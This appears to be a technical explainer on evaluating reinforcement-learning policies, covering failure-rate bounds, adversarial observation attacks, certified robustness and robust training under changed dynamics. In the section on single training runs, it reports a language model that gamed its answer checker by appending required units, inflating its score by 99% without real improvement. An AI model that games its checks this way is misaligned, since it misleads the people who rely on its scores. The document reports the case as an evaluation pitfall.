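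A second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality, is the smallest number of settings a developer must tune for each environment to keep 95% of the fully tuned score. It distinguishes an algorithm with one sensitive setting from an algorithm with a dozen.

Both measures depend on the environments and the range of settings searched. Adkins and colleagues excluded any setting that diverged in more than 10% of runs and, for the rest, averaged only the runs that didn't diverge. This is sensible for studying peak performance, but a developer worried about stability needs to know how often each setting diverged.

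### Bounding a failure rate

Ten runs without a failure don't show that failures are impossible. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of n independent runs fails, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 26% for 10 runs and about 3% for 100 runs. For larger n, it is close to 3/n. One failure in 100 runs raises the bound to 4.7%.

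The formula also works for test episodes, where it bounds the failure rate of a single policy. If a policy completes 3,000 random test episodes without a fall, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%. However, those episodes all come from one training run, and one good run leaves an upper bound of 95% on the share of runs that go wrong.

Random testing is impractical for failures that are rare but serious. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) gives the example of an agent that must fail no more than once per 100 million miles on average. Showing this by random testing would take about 300 million miles of driving without a failure.

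The paper's alternative is to train a predictor that estimates the probability of failure from the starting conditions, then test the conditions with high predicted risk. A good agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the predictor also learns from data gathered earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. Random search needed 198 times as many tests as this method to find failures in one experiment, and 3,100 times as many in another.

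Directed search finds failures, but the tester can't tell from the raw count how common they are in use, because the tests favor hard cases. **Importance sampling** corrects for this by weighting each test by how often its condition occurs in use divided by how often it occurs in testing. Suppose 1% of the robot's episodes take place on wet tiles, where it falls once in 100 attempts, and it never falls elsewhere. Its failure rate is 0.0001, so 10,000 random episodes would contain one fall on average. If the tester puts half the episodes on wet tiles, 10,000 episodes contain about 50 falls. Each fall has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02/10,000 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 14% of its value.

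The weights help only if the tests include the conditions that cause failures. If the robot also falls in low sunlight and the predictor rates low sunlight as harmless, few tests will include it. The estimate will usually be too low, and will jump when one of those tests fails because that fall carries a large weight. If no test includes low sunlight, the estimate misses those falls. A tester should therefore include some random episodes, and shouldn't treat a search that found no failures as proof of a low failure rate.

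### When a model can be trained only once

Developers of large language models may object that none of this is practical for them. Mathieu and colleagues accept that doing enough runs is impossible when each one lasts weeks or months. Agarwal and colleagues cite a figure of over 1,000 days of GPU time for just five runs on some 50 Atari games.

The objection is right about claims about the training method. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on language models, had two control runs. Based on the variance between them, the smallest detectable effect was about 0.03. But two runs give a very imprecise estimate of variance. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the measured value.

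The objection is weaker against tests of the policy that the developer will release. Users will use only that policy, and the developer can run it for thousands of episodes to bound its failure rate without training it again. The bound no longer applies once the developer retrains the policy.

A developer can also repeat only the reinforcement-learning stage from the same pretrained model, or repeat the whole process with a smaller model. Ten small runs can expose a bug or a badly chosen setting, and if three of them collapse, the developer has good reason to distrust the method at full size. But consistent results from small runs don't show that the large model will be as consistent, because size changes both how training behaves and what the model can exploit.

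One experiment in *What Outcome RL Buys* rewarded failed answers that set the problem up correctly. Every trend was flat at one-twelfth of the full scale, but at full scale the model learned to append the units that the answer checker required. Its apparent score rose by 99% with no real improvement. Repeating the small run with more seeds would have estimated the flat trends more precisely without revealing the exploit.

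## Robustness to errors in what the agent observes

A policy chooses its actions from sensor readings, and real sensors are never exact. A policy that scores well in a simulator with perfect readings may therefore fail on a machine whose readings are slightly wrong.

### Noise, bias and the worst case

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 15 metres per second. Its policy applies the brakes when the measured distance falls below 20 metres and keeps them on. At a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 18.75 metres to stop, so with an exact sensor it stops just over a metre from the wall. But if the sensor can be off by up to 2 metres, it may read 21 metres when the true distance is 19, and the car may then brake too late to avoid the wall.

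Random noise differs from one reading to the next. If the sensor takes 100 readings a second and all errors between −2 and 2 metres are equally likely, at least one reading almost always falls below 20 metres in time, and the chance that the car brakes too late is about two in a million.

Systematic bias is the same in every reading. If the sensor always overestimates the distance by 2 metres, the car brakes 18 metres from the wall and hits it at about 3 metres per second on every approach. If the sensor always underestimates the distance by 2 metres, the car only stops early.

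A worst-case perturbation is whichever allowed error does the most harm at each moment. For the car, it is the same as the harmful bias, but in other tasks it can be worse than any constant error. A balancing robot whose tilt sensor is always off by 2 degrees may only lean by 2 degrees. If the error changes sign with every sway, so that the robot keeps pushing the wrong way, the sways can grow until it falls.

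### The state-adversarial decision process

The usual formal model of worst-case errors comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They call it the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each time step goes as follows:

1. The environment is in a true state s.
2. An imaginary opponent, the adversary, picks a state s′ from a set B(s) of allowed readings.
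3. The policy chooses an action as if the state were s′.
4. The environment responds to that action from the true state s.

For the car, B(19) contains every distance from 17 to 21 metres. The adversary changes only the readings, so slippery roads and other drivers need separate tests. The value of a state is the expected return under the most harmful choices:

V(s) = min over s′ in B(s) of Σ π(a | s′) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s″ | s, a) V(s″) ]

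Here π(a | s′) is the probability that the policy takes action a when the observed state is s′, the outer sum runs over actions, and the inner sum runs over next states s″. For a fixed policy, this update is a contraction, so repeating it converges to the worst-case values, just as value iteration converges to the ordinary ones.

Finding the best policy is harder. Zhang and colleagues built an example with three states in which the ordinary optimal policy earns nothing, because the adversary can always alter its observations so that it takes the wrong action. A policy that ignores its observations and acts at random earns something. They also proved that sometimes no policy is best from every state.

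*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, more encouraging result that the ordinary optimal policy is also the best one under attack if no allowed error changes which action is right. A car that should stop as close to the wall as possible doesn't meet this condition. True distances of 18 and 20 metres can both give a reading of 19, but the car has to brake at 18 and should keep driving at 20.

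Zhang and colleagues also bounded how much return an adversary can take away. The bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Let D be this distance between the policy's actions with the true reading and with the worst allowed one. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that the original constant was wrong. Their corrected bound is

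loss of return ≤ 2 R D / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest possible reward in one step, ignoring its sign, and D is an average over the states that the policy visits. With γ = 0.99, the constant rises only from 19,802 R to 20,000 R. The bound is very loose in either form. Discounted returns always lie between −100 R and 100 R, so no loss can exceed 200 R, and the bound adds nothing to this unless D is below 1%.

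### How small errors grow or die out

An error in one observation changes the agent's action, which changes the next state and every state after it, so the size of the initial error doesn't determine how much harm it does.

Suppose two policies steer a car along a lane, and sensor errors push the car up to one centimetre sideways at each step. One policy reduces any sideways offset by 5% per step, while the other increases it by 5%. The offset never exceeds 20 centimetres under the first policy, but it can reach 26 metres after 100 steps under the second.

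The Lyapunov exponent measures this growth. Start the system twice from almost the same state, with a gap d₀ between the two starts, and let dₜ be the gap after t steps. The exponent is

λ = limit of (1/t) ln(dₜ/d₀)

as d₀ shrinks to zero and t grows. It is ln 0.95, or −0.051, for the first policy and ln 1.05, or 0.049, for the second. The reciprocal, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, which is about 20 steps for the second policy. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes it as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless.

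A system has one Lyapunov exponent for each dimension of its state. If the largest is positive but their sum is negative, nearby paths separate exponentially yet stay within a limited region. This behavior is called chaos, and it can occur in a system with no randomness.

*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) measured these exponents for policies trained with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment. Each algorithm was trained on seven simulated control tasks, with three seeds per task. When no policy acted, the largest exponent was zero, so the growth came from the trained policies. On the simplest tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, SAC and TD3 policies had negative exponents. On the four tasks with a walker or a cheetah, policies from all three algorithms produced chaos.

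In one example, changing the initial angle of a SAC walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees made its movements clearly different after about 50 steps. The total reward also varied considerably between starts that differed this slightly. A developer could therefore see a good average reward from this policy and still be unable to predict how a particular walk would go.

A robot can still succeed at its task when the exponent is positive, however. Dreamer V3 scored 973 out of a possible 1,000 for making the walker stand, although its exponent there was 0.169, the highest of its seven exponents. Two walkers can be out of step with each other and both stay upright. A negative exponent describes only the effect of very small disturbances, so a larger disturbance could still knock the robot over.

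To reduce the chaos, Young and Pugeault added a penalty to Dreamer V3 that grows when the model's predictions of the future spread apart. On the walking task, the exponent fell from 0.161 to 0.141. At the lower rate, a gap of 0.0001 takes about 66 steps to grow to 1 instead of about 57, a delay of only nine steps. The exponent fell further on the standing task, to 0.065, but rose on one of the seven tasks. When they added random noise to every observation, the penalty improved the score on four of six tasks and made little difference on the other two.

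The same researchers had better results with another method in *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026). They ran a trained policy from 128 starting states, kept the path with the highest reward, and trained the policy further, rewarding it only for staying close to that path. For a walking humanoid trained with SAC, the exponent fell from 0.192 to 0.003 and the score rose from 920 to 940. By the same calculation as before, a gap of 0.0001 would take about 2,700 steps to reach 1, which is longer than the episode.

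The method didn't help PPO on the walking task, where the average exponent rose slightly and the score fell from 961 to 904. PPO never learned the humanoid tasks, so its low exponents there come from policies that failed. Young and Pugeault warn that the method may work poorly if the robot starts far from the chosen path or if its sensors miss part of the state.

### Searching for the worst errors

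Testers can't try every possible sequence of sensor errors, so they use algorithms to search for harmful ones. According to *RoAd-RL* (2026), Sandy Huang and colleagues gave the first systematic demonstration of such a search in 2017. They applied a method from image classification to policies that played Atari games. The method uses the network's gradient to find a small change to each pixel that would mislead the policy. These changes were enough to ruin its play. Other researchers soon showed that an attacker can succeed by changing only a few observations at critical moments.

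Tests of this kind differ in how they choose the error. The simplest use a value function to find an error that pushes the policy towards a low-value action in the current state. Their strength depends on how accurate that function is, and the critic from training may be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed learning a new value function for the finished policy. They also proposed a test that uses no value function and instead searches for the error that changes the action most.

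A stronger approach is to train the adversary by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reducing the policy's reward. The adversary can then plan over the whole episode. For example, it might let a robot speed up for 50 steps, which doesn't immediately reduce the robot's reward, because a fast robot is easier to trip.

Li and colleagues compared six tests on policies trained with standard methods. The number beside each task is the largest error allowed in any one reading, measured in the scaled units the network receives.

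| Test | Hopper (0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) | HalfCheetah (0.15) | Ant (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 3,081 | 4,662 | 5,048 | 5,381 |
| Random errors | 2,923 | 4,628 | 4,463 | 5,329 |
| Errors chosen with the training critic | 2,035 | 4,584 | 3,281 | 4,696 |
| Largest change in action | 1,763 | 4,507 | 918 | 1,768 |
| Errors chosen with a new value function | 756 | 1,062 | 1,049 | 1,097 |
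| Trained adversary | 79 | 719 | −213 | −1,398 |
| Trained adversary that first picks a bad change of action | 823 | 336 | −69 | −3,107 |

On Walker2d, the first three tests reduced the return by at most 3% and the last three by at least 77%, so a developer who stopped after the third would have called the policy robust. The plain trained adversary did the most harm on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and the two-stage version did the most on the other tasks.

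A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness because every attack gives only an upper limit on the worst-case return. If the strongest adversary found cuts the return to 2,000, the true worst case is 2,000 or lower. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), several early defences proved vulnerable to later, stronger attacks.

Learned attacks are also sensitive to their own settings. Andam and colleagues therefore tested each method with 2,328 adversaries per task, where earlier studies had used 30, 50 or 216. The tests took about 1,400 processor-hours for each method and task, while training a policy took only two to three hours.

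### Defences and what they cost

The car could allow for sensor error by braking at a reading of 22 metres instead of 20, so that it always brakes at a true distance of at least 20 metres. But when the reading is accurate, it would then stop more than 3 metres from the wall instead of just over 1. Defences for neural-network policies often make a similar trade, giving up some performance when observations are accurate to be more robust when they are not.

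A smoothness penalty discourages the policy from changing its action when the reading changes slightly. During training, the algorithm minimizes

ordinary loss + κ × (largest change in the action distribution over all readings in B(s))

averaged over the states in the data, where κ sets the strength of the penalty. Finding the largest change is itself a search problem. The algorithm can search for it with noisy gradient steps or calculate an upper limit on it.

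The bound on lost return justifies the penalty, which reduces D. But the bound only compares a policy's return under attack with its return under normal conditions. A car that never brakes ignores its readings, so its D is zero and an adversary can't make it worse, but it hits the wall every time. The ordinary loss has to prevent such policies.

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty with PPO. On a simulated humanoid with observation errors of up to 0.075, the strongest of their five attacks cut the return of ordinary PPO from 5,271 to 884. With the penalty, the return was 6,624 without attack and 6,074 under the strongest attack, so the penalty also improved normal performance on this task. They trained each version at least 15 times per task, and most policies trained with the penalty did better under attack than those trained without it.

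The penalty had a similar benefit in Atari games when each pixel changed by at most one brightness level out of 255. In Pong, these changes lowered ordinary DQN's score from 21 (winning every point) to −21 (losing every point). DQN with the penalty still scored 21.

Developers can also train the policy on attacked observations, but the simple version of this often fails. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the observations in half of PPO's training steps on Hopper, its return without attacks dropped from 3,168 to 174. A more careful version trains the policy and an adversary against each other, but needs twice as many interactions with the environment.

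Li and colleagues found that such training improved the return under the strongest attack on all four of their tasks, but lowered the return without an attack by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 68% on Ant and 72% on HalfCheetah. They argue that the strongest adversary makes learning harder by creating many points where the gradient vanishes and the policy is robust but poor, so training gets stuck there. In their view, robustness and performance don't conflict in principle here. Their method weakens the adversary during training, and they report that it consistently does better than the standard version.

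Andam and colleagues instead adjust the strength of the penalty automatically. The developer sets the maximum fraction of its normal return that the policy may lose under attack. The algorithm strengthens the penalty when its estimate of the loss exceeds that limit and weakens it otherwise. The table shows the normal return before each arrow and the return under the strongest attack after it.

| Training | HalfCheetah (0.15) | Hopper (0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) |
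|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Li and colleagues) | 5,048 → −213 | 3,081 → 79 | 4,662 → 336 |
| Against an adversary (Li and colleagues) | 1,412 → 1,079 | 2,101 → 1,001 | 2,095 → 1,270 |
| Fixed penalty (Andam and colleagues) | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Adjusted penalty, best variant (Andam and colleagues) | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |

The best variant lost only 4% on HalfCheetah and 17% on Walker2d, but 43% on Hopper. The Walker2d and Hopper losses exceeded the policies' stated limits of 10% and 20%, respectively. The algorithm does not guarantee these limits because, to keep training practical, it leaves out some terms of the bound and estimates others from recent data.

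The fixed penalty's return on Walker2d fell from 6,129 to 401, which also suggests that older results may overstate how robust this defence is. With errors of the same size, Zhang and colleagues had reported returns of 2,076 and 2,468 for two versions of the defence under their strongest attack. The two studies trained different policies, so the newer study's stronger attacks may explain only part of the gap.

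Andam and colleagues' figures may still be too favourable for a safety decision. They tested several policies for each method and chose the best, so the figures don't show how a typical training run would perform. They also report the interquartile mean over 1,000 episodes, which leaves out the lowest-scoring quarter of episodes and can hide falls in them.

### Bounding what the network can output

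A certificate is a proof that covers all bad errors, so it removes the need to search for them. The most direct method calculates the range of outputs a network can produce for a range of inputs.

Suppose one unit of the car's network computes the braking force as max(0, 20 − x), where x is the distance reading, which can be off by up to 2 metres. At a true distance of 17 metres, x lies between 15 and 19, so the force lies between 1 and 5 and the car certainly brakes. At 19 metres, x lies between 17 and 21, so the force lies between 0 and 3 and the car might not brake.

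For a whole network, the algorithm repeats this calculation layer by layer. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it takes the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. The ranges can become much too wide because the calculation treats units as if they varied independently. For example, if two units both equal x, which is between 15 and 19, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the calculation gives a range from −4 to 4. More precise methods track how each unit depends on the original inputs, which takes more computation.

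Because the ranges are too wide, a missing certificate doesn't prove that a policy is fragile. Zhang and colleagues trained one version of DQN that scored a perfect 21 in Pong under attack, yet their bounds could not certify any of its actions.

An agent can also use these bounds to choose actions. A 2020 method by Lütjens and colleagues, described in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026), calculates the lowest possible value of each action over all the states that the reading could represent. The agent then takes the action with the highest guaranteed value.

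Guarantees for single actions don't easily extend to a whole episode. If no allowed error can change any action, the episode proceeds as it would without errors. But if an error can change one action, the agent may reach new states, which need their own guarantees. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a million paths to check.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does not require analysing the network; the developer adds random noise to every reading before it reaches the policy. If the noise is large compared with the adversary's error, the policy's inputs have nearly the same distribution with or without the error.

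Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the adversary shifts one reading by δ. The noisy reading then follows a bell curve centred on s + δ instead of s, and the two curves cross halfway between their centres. The shifted curve has a probability of Φ(δ/2σ) beyond the crossing point, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The original curve has a probability of 1 − Φ(δ/2σ) there. The total variation distance between them is the difference,

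2Φ(δ/2σ) − 1

The error affects later events only through this reading, so it can't change the probability of any outcome by more than that amount.

For example, suppose a car with noise of σ = 2 metres added to its readings stops safely in 99% of tests, and the adversary can shift one reading by δ = 2 metres. The formula gives 0.38, so the car stops safely at least 61% of the time. A sharper calculation uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to identify the outcome that the shift could affect most, and guarantees a success rate of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.99) − δ/σ), or about 91%. More noise would strengthen the guarantee but make the car drive worse, and the guarantee applies only to the car with the noise added.

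The same proof applies to the many readings in an episode if the adversary fixes all its errors in advance, because the errors then form one long list of shifts. But an adaptive adversary can see how the noise affects the car before choosing its next error. Its errors then depend on the earlier noise, so the readings no longer follow a simple shifted bell curve.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi solved this problem in a 2021 paper on policy smoothing. They proved that the adaptive case can be reduced to an adversary that uses its entire budget on the first step, as Li, Panda and Xiang explain. The guarantee for a single shift therefore also holds for an adaptive adversary with the same total budget.

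That total budget is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so persistent errors use it up quickly. An error of 0.2 metres in each of 100 readings requires a budget of 2 metres. The car's sensor may be off by 2 metres in every reading, which requires a budget of 20 metres over 100 readings. At that budget, the minimum success rate the formula guarantees is practically zero.

Wu and colleagues (2022) also use smoothing to certify single decisions. They average the action values over many noisy copies of the observation, which makes the values change slowly as the observation changes. The gap between the two highest averaged values then determines how far the observation can move with the best action guaranteed to stay the same. For whole episodes, they certify the return either from complete noisy runs or by searching through the action changes an adversary could cause.

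### Certified bounds for risk-averse policies

Most certificates give a floor on the average return, which can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang certify a risk-sensitive measure instead:

U = (1/β) ln E[exp(βG)]

where G is the return and β is negative. For small β, U is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so it falls when returns vary more. If a policy earns 1 in 95% of episodes and −1 in the rest, its mean return is 0.90, but with β = −0.6 its U is only 0.82.

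The method adds noise to the readings, runs the policy many times, and calculates how low U could fall if an adversary changed the distribution of outcomes by the largest permitted amount. This lower bound holds with 99% confidence after accounting for the limited number of runs.

They calculated floors for two kinds of budget: the sum of the absolute errors over the episode (the l₁ norm), and the square root of the sum of the squared errors (the l₂ norm). The tasks were a moon landing, balancing a pole on a cart, and deciding when to repair a machine. For the moon landing, the budgets ranged from 0 to 1, with noise of 0.05. At a budget of 0.3, the formula for total variation distance gives 0.997, so the floor can be little better than the worst return the policy could produce. These budgets cover the whole episode, so they can't be compared directly with the limits on each reading in the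 attack tests.

Training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified lower bound, especially for larger budgets, but too much risk aversion lowered it again. In the moon-landing task, Li, Panda and Xiang found that the lower bound on the ordinary average return rose as they changed the β used in training from −0.3 to −0.7, then dropped at −0.8.

The repair task suggests why. Maintenance costs 2, but a machine that wears out completely costs 5. A moderately risk-averse policy repairs the machine earlier, so a misread wear level is less likely to lead to a costly delay. An extremely risk-averse policy repairs the machine so early that the extra maintenance costs more than it saves.

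The proof assumes that the adversary changes only the first observation. Li, Panda and Xiang justify this by noting that an early error affects everything that follows, but this alone doesn't rule out greater harm from later errors. The reduction by Kumar and colleagues supports the assumption for bell-shaped noise and the l₂ budget.

### What a certificate leaves out

A robustness certificate covers only the errors in its stated set. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that most studies limit how much the observed numbers can change. But real sensor faults can be large. If a camera slips and its picture shifts by ten pixels, many pixel values change a lot, although the picture still looks normal to a person. A blocked distance sensor may read 100 metres when the wall is 5 metres away.

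The proof also depends on how the developer obtained the sample runs. If they come from a simulator in which the brakes work better than on the real car, the calculated floor applies only to the simulated car. Like a tested failure rate, the floor no longer applies once the developer retrains the policy.

Finally, a guaranteed minimum average return still allows accidents in individual episodes. The walking robot could have a certified average of at least 80 and still fall in one episode out of ten.

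## Robustness to a changed environment

A policy can fail even with exact sensor readings if the environment differs from the one it trained in. For example, a robot may carry a heavier load, its motors may weaken with age, or the people and machines around it may behave differently.

### The worst transition model

Suppose the walking robot can take a short path or a long one. The short path crosses a smooth floor, and the robot earns 10 if it gets across and −100 if it falls. The long path avoids the smooth floor and is worth 3. If the probability of a fall is p, the short path is worth

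10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

At p = 0.05, the short path's expected return is 4.5, so a robot trained in a simulator with that probability takes the short path. At p = 0.15, the return is −6.5. The two paths are equally good at p = 7/110, or about 0.064, so a small error in the simulator's value of p can make the robot choose the wrong path.

The robust Markov decision process is the formal model of this problem. Garud Iyengar published its theory in 2005, as did Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. The developer replaces the single transition model P with an uncertainty set of possible models, and looks for the policy π that maximises

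min over P in the set of J(π, P)

where J(π, P) is the expected return of π when the environment follows P. An imaginary opponent called nature picks the most harmful model. If the set contains every p from 0.05 to 0.15, nature picks 0.15 for the short path, so the robust policy takes the long one. This choice costs the robot 1.5 if p is really 0.05 and saves it 9.5 if p is 0.15.

Errors in carrying out actions can also be treated as a change in the transition model. If a motor delivers the torque a + e instead of a, the next state follows P(s′ | s, a + e) instead of P(s′ | s, a). With a delay, the state must also include the commands that the robot has issued but not yet carried out, because its next movement depends on them. Other agents count as part of the environment as long as they don't adapt to the policy.

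### One choice at every state

The problem becomes tractable under an assumption called rectangularity, which says that nature chooses separately for each state and action, and that no choice restricts another. The robust value then has its own Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ min over P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the minimum covers the models allowed for that state and action. To find it, the algorithm needs only the values of the next states. Like the maximum over actions, the minimum can't widen the gap between two tables of values, so value iteration still converges. Without rectangularity, nature's choice in one state would limit its choices elsewhere, and the algorithm could no longer solve the problem one state at a time.

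But the assumption can make a policy too cautious. Suppose the short path has a ramp followed by a windy bridge, and the robot carries a parcel of unknown weight. With a heavy parcel, the robot has a 4% chance of falling on the ramp and a 1% chance of falling on the bridge. With a light parcel, these figures are reversed. The chance of a fall is about 5.0% either way, and the short path is worth about 4.5. A rectangular set also allows the parcel to be heavy on the ramp and light on the bridge, which raises the chance of a fall to 7.8% and lowers the path's value to 1.4. The robust policy therefore takes the long path, even though the parcel's weight can't change along the way.

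Rectangularity is more realistic for gusts of wind, which change from moment to moment. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) makes this distinction about its own tests, in which the masses stay fixed for a whole episode while random forces vary at every step.

The size of the set matters as much as its shape. A common choice is to include every model whose KL divergence from the training model is at most ε. If the robot's training model has p = 0.05, setting ε = 0.070 allows p to rise to 0.15, but ε = 0.0018 already allows 0.064, which is enough to make the robot switch paths. A developer who doesn't translate ε into a physical change can't tell what the policy is protected against.

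### Training for the average, the worst case or the bad tail

Neural-network policies are used in problems with too many states for an algorithm to solve the robust Bellman equation exactly. Developers instead train the policies in many simulated environments, and the main methods differ in how much weight they give to environments where the policy performs poorly.

**Domain randomisation** draws new physical parameters, such as mass and friction, for each episode and maximises the average return.

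Adversarial training works as it does for sensor errors, except that the adversary disturbs the robot itself, for example by pushing it. This training is meant to prepare the robot for the worst case, but it covers only the disturbances the adversary finds. It can also become unstable when both agents keep changing.

Risk-sensitive training maximises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst fraction of the sampled environments. If the fraction is 100%, this is the same as domain randomisation. As the fraction approaches zero, the objective approaches the worst-case return.

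These methods can choose different paths on the same floors. Suppose the robot's fall probability is 0.05 on 90% of the sampled floors and 0.15 on the rest. The average is 0.06, which makes the short path worth 3.4, so domain randomisation favours it. Adversarial training favours the long path because an adversary that can choose the floor picks one with a fall probability of 0.15. Risk-sensitive training on the worst 20% of floors also favours the long path, because half of those floors are slippery and the short path is worth −1 on average across them. It would switch to the short path if the developer raised the 20% to above about 73%.

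A company with 1,000 such robots would earn more in total from the short path, but about 100 of them would work on floors where one crossing in seven ends in a fall.

### Robust adversarial policy optimization

Kim and Sreenath's algorithm, RAPO, puts extra weight on bad outcomes in two ways.

The first applies to single steps. When the uncertainty set is a KL budget, the most harmful model in the set multiplies the probability of each next state by e^(−ηV(s′)) and rescales the results to sum to 1, which makes low-value states more likely. In the robot's choice of paths, η = 0.011 raises the probability of a fall from 0.05 to 0.15. The algorithm only has to find η instead of searching the whole set. Solving for η at every step would be slow, so a small network learns to predict it.

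The second applies to whole environments. RAPO keeps a collection of simulators with different physical parameters and estimates how well the current policy does in each. It gives more weight to those where the policy does badly, while a second limit on KL divergence stops all the weight from going to the worst one. PPO then updates the policy using the results.

Kim and Sreenath tested robustness on Walker2d by scaling the robot's mass, inertia, friction or motor torque from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal value, with five seeds. The training range was 0.8 to 1.2. Within it, RAPO scored about as well as ordinary PPO. Outside it, RAPO's return fell only modestly, while PPO's collapsed, domain randomisation only slowed the decline, and adversarial training was unstable. EPOpt, a risk-sensitive method, was too conservative. Removing either of RAPO's two parts made the policy less robust. Friction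 above the normal value made no difference to the forces on the robot, so the friction test only measured robustness to lower friction.

In the other task, a quadrotor (a small aircraft with four rotors) had to carry a payload on a flexible cable along a looping path. The payload weighed up to 0.25 kg in training and 0.5 kg in the changed environment, and the cable's length went from at most 0.5 m to 1 m. The range of random forces and torques also doubled.

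| Training method | Tracking error, training conditions (cm) | Tracking error, changed conditions (cm) | Crashes, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt (risk-sensitive) | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Adversarial training | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

The tracking errors exclude episodes that ended in a crash, which favors the methods that crashed most. RAPO had the smallest error under the changed conditions and no crashes, so its tracking advantage is convincing in this one setting.

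The crash rates are weaker evidence. Kim and Sreenath report 20 test episodes, but a 12% crash rate would mean 2.4 crashes, so at least some of the percentages must come from a different number of episodes. If RAPO did fly 20 episodes without a crash, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate is 14%, so its lead over domain randomisation could be due to chance.

### Sweeping a physical parameter

A developer can find the limits of any finished policy by changing one physical parameter in small steps and recording both the return and the safety violations. Suppose the walking robot has its original rewards of 100 and −100, and its makers accept a fall rate of up to 5%. They test it for 1,000 episodes at each level of floor friction:

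| Friction, compared with normal | Score | Falls | 95% upper bound on fall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98 | 10 | 2% |
| 90% | 96 | 20 | 3% |
| 80% | 94 | 30 | 4% |
| 70% | 91 | 45 | 6% |
| 60% | 70 | 150 | 17% |

The permitted range ends at 80%. At 70%, the robot fell in only 4.5% of the episodes, but the upper bound on the fall rate exceeds the limit. The score is still 91 at 70%, so a plot of the return alone would barely show the problem.

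Sweeping one parameter at a time can miss harmful combinations. A robot with 20% more mass has 83% of its normal torque per kilogram, and one with 20% less torque has 80%. A robot with both changes has only 67%. But testing every combination soon requires far more tests. Kim and Sreenath's four sweeps have 11 settings each, or 44 in all, while a full grid would have 14,641.

Robust-Gymnasium, a benchmark released in 2025, provides more than 60 simulated tasks in which developers can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or dynamics.

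### Mapping a permitted operating range

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test that a buyer can run without seeing a policy's network or how the vendor trained it. The buyer only has to send observations to the policy and receive its actions.

An episode counts as a failure if the agent doesn't complete its task or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget. The test includes both criteria because using only one can miss failures of the other kind. For example, a four-legged robot trained with PPO exceeded its budget in 97.5% of normal episodes. With noise of strength 0.05 on its sensors, it never exceeded the budget, but it failed its task in 86% of episodes.

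The test goes as follows:

1. The buyer chooses a grid of noise levels, such as 0, 0.05 and 0.10 for the sensors and the same for the actions, which gives nine settings.
2. The policy runs for 10,000 episodes at each setting.
3. The buyer calculates an exact upper bound on the failure rate at each setting, called the Clopper–Pearson bound. It extends the earlier formula for zero failures to any number of failures.
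4. A setting passes if its bound is at most 5%. The passing settings make up the permitted range, which GS and colleagues call the operational design domain.

With a Bonferroni correction for the nine settings, the buyer can be at least 90% confident that all nine true failure rates lie below their bounds. A single setting without that correction would pass with no failures in 45 episodes, or with 100 failures in 2,275 episodes.

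GS and colleagues tested four training algorithms on three simulated robots. Only TRPO-Lagrangian produced policies that passed at any setting on the noise grids. Like TRPO, on which it is based, it limits the KL divergence of each update, but it also adds a penalty that it adjusts to control the safety cost. With uniformly distributed action noise, the four-legged robot trained with it failed in 0.8% of episodes at strength 0, 3.4% at 0.05 and 16.2% at 0.10, so the limit of its permitted range lies between 0.05 and 0.10.

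The results for its simulated car, which must reach goals while avoiding hazards, are less tidy:

| Change | Failure rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |
| Bell-curve action noise, strength 0.10 | 4.4% | 4.8% | Pass |
| Actions delayed by 5 steps | 4.2% | 4.7% | Pass |
| Mass and friction both 25% lower | 5.3% | 5.8% | Fail |
| Mild change of layout | 18.9% | 19.9% | Fail |
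| Bell-curve sensor noise, strength 0.05 | 74.1% | 75.1% | Fail |

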